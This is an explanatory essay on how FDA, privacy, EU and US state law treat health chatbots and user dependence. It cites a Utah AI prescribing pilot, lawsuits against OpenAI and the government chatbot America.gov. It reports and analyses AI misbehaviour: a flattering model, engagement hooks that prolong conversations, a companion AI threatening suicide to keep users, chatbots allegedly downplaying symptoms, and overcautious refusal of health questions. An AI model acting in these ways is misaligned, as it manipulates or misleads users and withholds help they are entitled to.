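A chatbot company that discourages needless questions may lose daily users, so it has little commercial reason to do so before its competitors do. The law could give it a reason, but most of the rules that apply to health chatbots in December 2026 depend on what a company claims its product does, and few concern how often people return to it.

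### When is a chatbot a medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, the FDA also chooses not to regulate low-risk products that link healthy habits to a chronic disease, if the link is well accepted.

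The table shows how wording could decide the status of a single sleep feature in a chatbot. (The descriptions are invented but resemble FDA's own examples.)

| How the company describes the feature | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Tracks your sleep and helps you keep a regular bedtime" | Not a device |
| "Encourages good sleep, which may help you live well with type 2 diabetes" | Possibly a device, but FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
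| "Helps treat your anxiety disorder" | A device, outside the wellness policy |
| "Tells you whether you have sleep apnoea" | A device, outside the wellness policy |

The chatbot could give the same advice in all four cases.

A chatbot that lists possible causes of a lump doesn't fit the wellness category well. When a wellness product estimates a measure such as heart rate, FDA lets it suggest seeing a professional, but not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. General chatbots routinely do both. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the wellness guidance doesn't specifically address AI and that questions remain about generative AI. FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software the same day it released the wellness guidance. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out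 that neither document mentions AI and that FDA didn't ask for public comment on either. The exemption for clinical software covers advice to health professionals, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that advises patients.

General chatbots therefore stay unregulated mainly because their makers say they only provide information, and the FDA has chosen not to look much beyond that claim. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in January that if something only provides information "like ChatGPT or Google, we're not going to outrun that lion", MeriTalk reported. He made an exception for products that claim to be medical grade, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*.

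OpenAI says on its launch page for ChatGPT Health that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, written by two students for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre, argues that this disclaimer shouldn't settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can infer a company's intent from any relevant source, including the product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people bring their symptoms to ChatGPT. The article also treats the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as a deliberate design choice.

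That last step is too broad, since it would also cover a medical encyclopaedia, which does nothing to stop readers from diagnosing themselves. The argument is stronger for a chatbot that reads a woman's test results and tells her what to do about them. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that American adults could connect their medical records, and hundreds of doctors had helped build the feature by writing realistic cases. Even if the FDA has the power to treat such a product as a device, it has shown little sign of wanting to.

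The agency has begun to reconsider its approach. In August, FDA (2026) asked the public how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the proposal rates risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The proposal leaves open which functions count as devices. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that FDA received hundreds of comments. Covington says formal policy could still be months or years away.

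Even strict rules of this kind would miss much of the problem of dependence. They would address the harm from a wrong answer about a lump, but the woman who asks about her lump twenty times may get the right answer every time. Neither scale takes repetition into account.

### Who protects what people tell a chatbot?

The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle data for them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that HIPAA doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic when people share health information with their chatbots. If someone connects their hospital records to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's. The same goes for Anthropic's Claude, which has also let people connect their records since January, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green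 notes.

She then has to rely largely on the company's promises. OpenAI has said it won't use connected records to train its foundation models or target ads, and will delete them within 30 days if she disconnects her account, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026). If it broke such a promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, could sue it for deception. The FTC also requires many companies that hold personal health records but aren't covered by HIPAA to tell people about a breach. Washington State's My Health My Data Act generally requires consent before a company collects health data it doesn't need for the service a person asked for.

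None of these rules stops a company from using a person's long health history to make its product harder to leave. A right to move that history to a competitor would address this more directly. People in the European Union already have a right to transfer data they have provided, but this helps only if a rival chatbot can use the data.

### The rules closest to dependence

Several newer laws deal with manipulation, companionship or claims of professional skill. The table summarises them, along with the much older law that the FTC enforces.

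| Law | In force since | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | The AI used manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploited a vulnerability, in a way that distorted behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | The operator of a companion chatbot failed to provide a required disclosure or safety measure |
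| California AB 489 | January 2026 | An AI or its advertising implied that a licensed health professional was giving the advice |
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | A company offered therapy to the public without a licensed professional |
| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | A mental health chatbot broke rules on disclosure, privacy or advertising |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | 1938 | A company misled consumers about something important, or caused substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh |

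The European ban comes closest to covering the design of engagement features. It could well apply to an AI companion that threatens suicide when someone tries to leave. A health assistant that ends an answer with a hint about a warning sign "most people miss" is a harder case. Someone would have to show that the hint seriously impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, led her to do something she wouldn't otherwise have done, and was likely to cause significant harm. A few extra minutes of reading would probably not meet that test.

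The EU ban on manipulation can apply even if a company meant no harm. But it covers techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", so it is arguable whether it covers flattery that began as an accident of training. A separate part of Article 5 bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Severe OCD could count as a disability, so a company that knowingly kept such patients asking for reassurance would be at greater legal risk. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the ban on manipulation already applied.

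California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT may qualify, but an assistant that only interprets blood tests probably doesn't. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are children to take a break. An early version of the bill would also have restricted "variable rewards", unpredictable rewards, like those from slot machines, that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part, which was the most relevant to dependence.

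California's other law, AB 489, would prevent a company from calling its chatbot "Dr Lee" and implying that a doctor is answering. It doesn't require medical disclaimers, which had nearly disappeared by 2025, so a chatbot that gives confident advice without claiming a licence can comply.

The Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but forbids them from letting it conduct therapy or make treatment decisions. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A general chatbot that makes no such claim is probably exempt too, even if people talk to it about their anxiety every night. Utah's law is harder to avoid with a disclaimer because it also covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. It restricts targeting ads based on what users type, which makes it the only law in the table that directly limits a way of making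 money from these conversations.

The FTC can act against a wider range of conduct, but it has to prove more than that people use a product often. Its best option is probably to allege deception. It accused DoNotPay of claiming, without testing, that its AI "robot lawyer" could replace a human lawyer. A company that made a similar claim about doctors could face a similar case. Unfairness is harder to prove. Regulators could argue that people can't reasonably avoid harm from advice they can't check, but the company would point to the people the same feature had helped.

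In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers and how the companies make money from engagement. Such an inquiry can uncover internal evidence, but it doesn't mean anyone broke the law.

The state laws also face federal opposition. The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 AI statutes across 48 states. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising the Department of Justice to challenge those it considers too burdensome. The order can't repeal a state law, so companies must still comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

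### What Utah allows an AI to prescribe

States license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Utah has taken a licensing approach, approving a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot began on 5 October (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

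The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

These numbers limit what the state can learn at each stage. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without one about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are minor, but not for chest pain.

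A general chatbot has no such list of permitted answers and no known set of patients whose results a doctor could review. Utah's approach would therefore be hard to extend to everything people ask ChatGPT. A state could use it for particular tasks, such as advice on a child's fever, and require evidence about each task before relaxing the checks. The pilot tests whether the AI prescribes safely, but a safe service could still benefit from customers who come back more often than they need to.

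### Could new rules change what companies gain?

Regulators could require companies to report measures of dependence. The share of users who keep asking the same health question would distinguish the woman with the lump from the woman with diabetes, which a daily return rate would not. Surveys could also measure how many people had tried to cut down. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report annually on how they handle users' suicidal thoughts, but not on dependence.

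Companies would have to analyse intimate conversations to produce such figures, which would intrude on users' privacy. They might also improve the figures by refusing to answer repeated questions, including those that mention a new symptom.

*Outside access to A/B test results* would let researchers see what companies learn when they change a product. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, though whether it covers a chatbot depends on how regulators classify it. Access alone might not have prevented OpenAI from releasing the flattering HH model in April 2025, because HH did well in the A/B tests. Outsiders would have needed a test of whether people became more willing to accept bad advice, so a rule on access would work better alongside a rule on what companies must measure.

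*Limits on health advertising* would reduce one reason to prolong conversations. OpenAI already keeps ads out of personal health conversations, but only by choice, and a law would prevent it from relaxing that rule whenever it needed money. The law wouldn't affect income from subscriptions, or from ads shown when people stay to discuss other topics.

Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and effectiveness of their devices. Two recent lawsuits against OpenAI test a similar idea for chatbots that advise the public directly.

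In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued over advice from GPT-4o. His complaint alleges that ChatGPT played down his dizziness and sharp swings in blood pressure, and said the symptoms didn't need attention unless they recurred eight to ten times. He put off treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a massive blood clot in his lungs. His claims include negligence and strict liability, which would require him to show that a defective product harmed him, but not that OpenAI was careless. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. He has asked the court to suspend ChatGPT's health feature until an independent audit shows that it is safe. OpenAI denies the allegations and says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

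In the other case, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. Neither case has established that ChatGPT caused the harm.

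Liability changes a company's behaviour more when more of the people it injures can prove their case. In an invented example, a feature that prolongs health conversations earns a company $5 million a year and leads 20 people to delay care, with harm worth $1 million each. If two of them win in court, the company pays $2 million and still gains $3 million. If all 20 won, it would lose $15 million. When only one victim in ten wins, courts could make the company pay for all the harm by awarding each winner ten times their own loss, though many legal systems don't allow this.

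Chatbots keep a written record of their advice, which helps victims. But a lawsuit requires an injury that a court can recognise and value. Someone who spends every evening asking about a harmless lump may have suffered a real loss without having a case worth bringing. Strict liability could also make chatbots send too many people to the doctor, since few would sue over a needless appointment.

### A chatbot without advertisers

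A government could instead provide a health chatbot that doesn't sell anything. The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) describes it as a chatbot that bases its answers on official government sources and was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News's medical correspondent, tried the government's chatbot soon after its launch. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports that it got some of her 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects right and others wrong. The chatbot had no advertisers and sold no subscriptions, so commercial incentives to keep her talking can't easily explain the mistakes. One physician's choice of 37 questions, several on politically contested subjects, can't show how accurate the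 chatbot is in general.

A chatbot that relies only on official sources protects users from rumours but passes on any errors in those sources. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines don't cause autism, although large studies have found no link. A chatbot limited to pages like that one would have little evidence with which to correct the error.

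A public chatbot is also accountable to politicians. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of the president's false claims, then stopped answering certain political questions, which led people to suspect interference. If officials changed its health answers in the same way, most users couldn't tell. Ynetnews' *White House embarrassment* reports that an earlier government nutrition chatbot, based on Grok, gave inappropriate dietary advice and cited fake studies.

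Officials can encourage overreliance too. On the day America.gov launched, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A public service would be more trustworthy if an independent body ran it and published regular tests of its answers, but public funding alone would not guarantee that.

### The case against more regulation

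Rules that make chatbots refuse health questions would most hurt people who can't get an appointment. A company that faces heavy penalties for bad advice may stop answering these questions, or may add the same advice to see a doctor to every reply. Banning AI therapy also doesn't make human therapists cheaper.

The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) defends the FDA's light approach because it spares new companies large costs and lets them offer health information without prior approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's aim of making these products safe and effective, but warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Both have a point about cost, which OpenAI or Google could bear more easily than a small company with a less addictive product.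 But neither addresses dependence, and lower costs don't make a company more willing to lose daily users.

Regulation could do more harm by delaying better models than by raising companies' costs. Suppose a new model would give wrong health advice 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the old one, and a review delays its release by six months. If the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day ask one question each, the delay leads to about 360 million extra wrong answers (40 million × 180 days × 5%). Most would be harmless, but some wouldn't, and nobody would count that harm as an effect of regulation.

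The same calculation works in reverse when an update makes a model worse, as HH did. FDA can already reduce this problem for other devices that use AI by approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. The manufacturer can then update the device within the plan without a new review each time. In its discussion paper, FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitored their products closely afterwards. A chatbot company could then release better models quickly, as long as it checked what happened to people who took the advice and withdrew any model that did worse.
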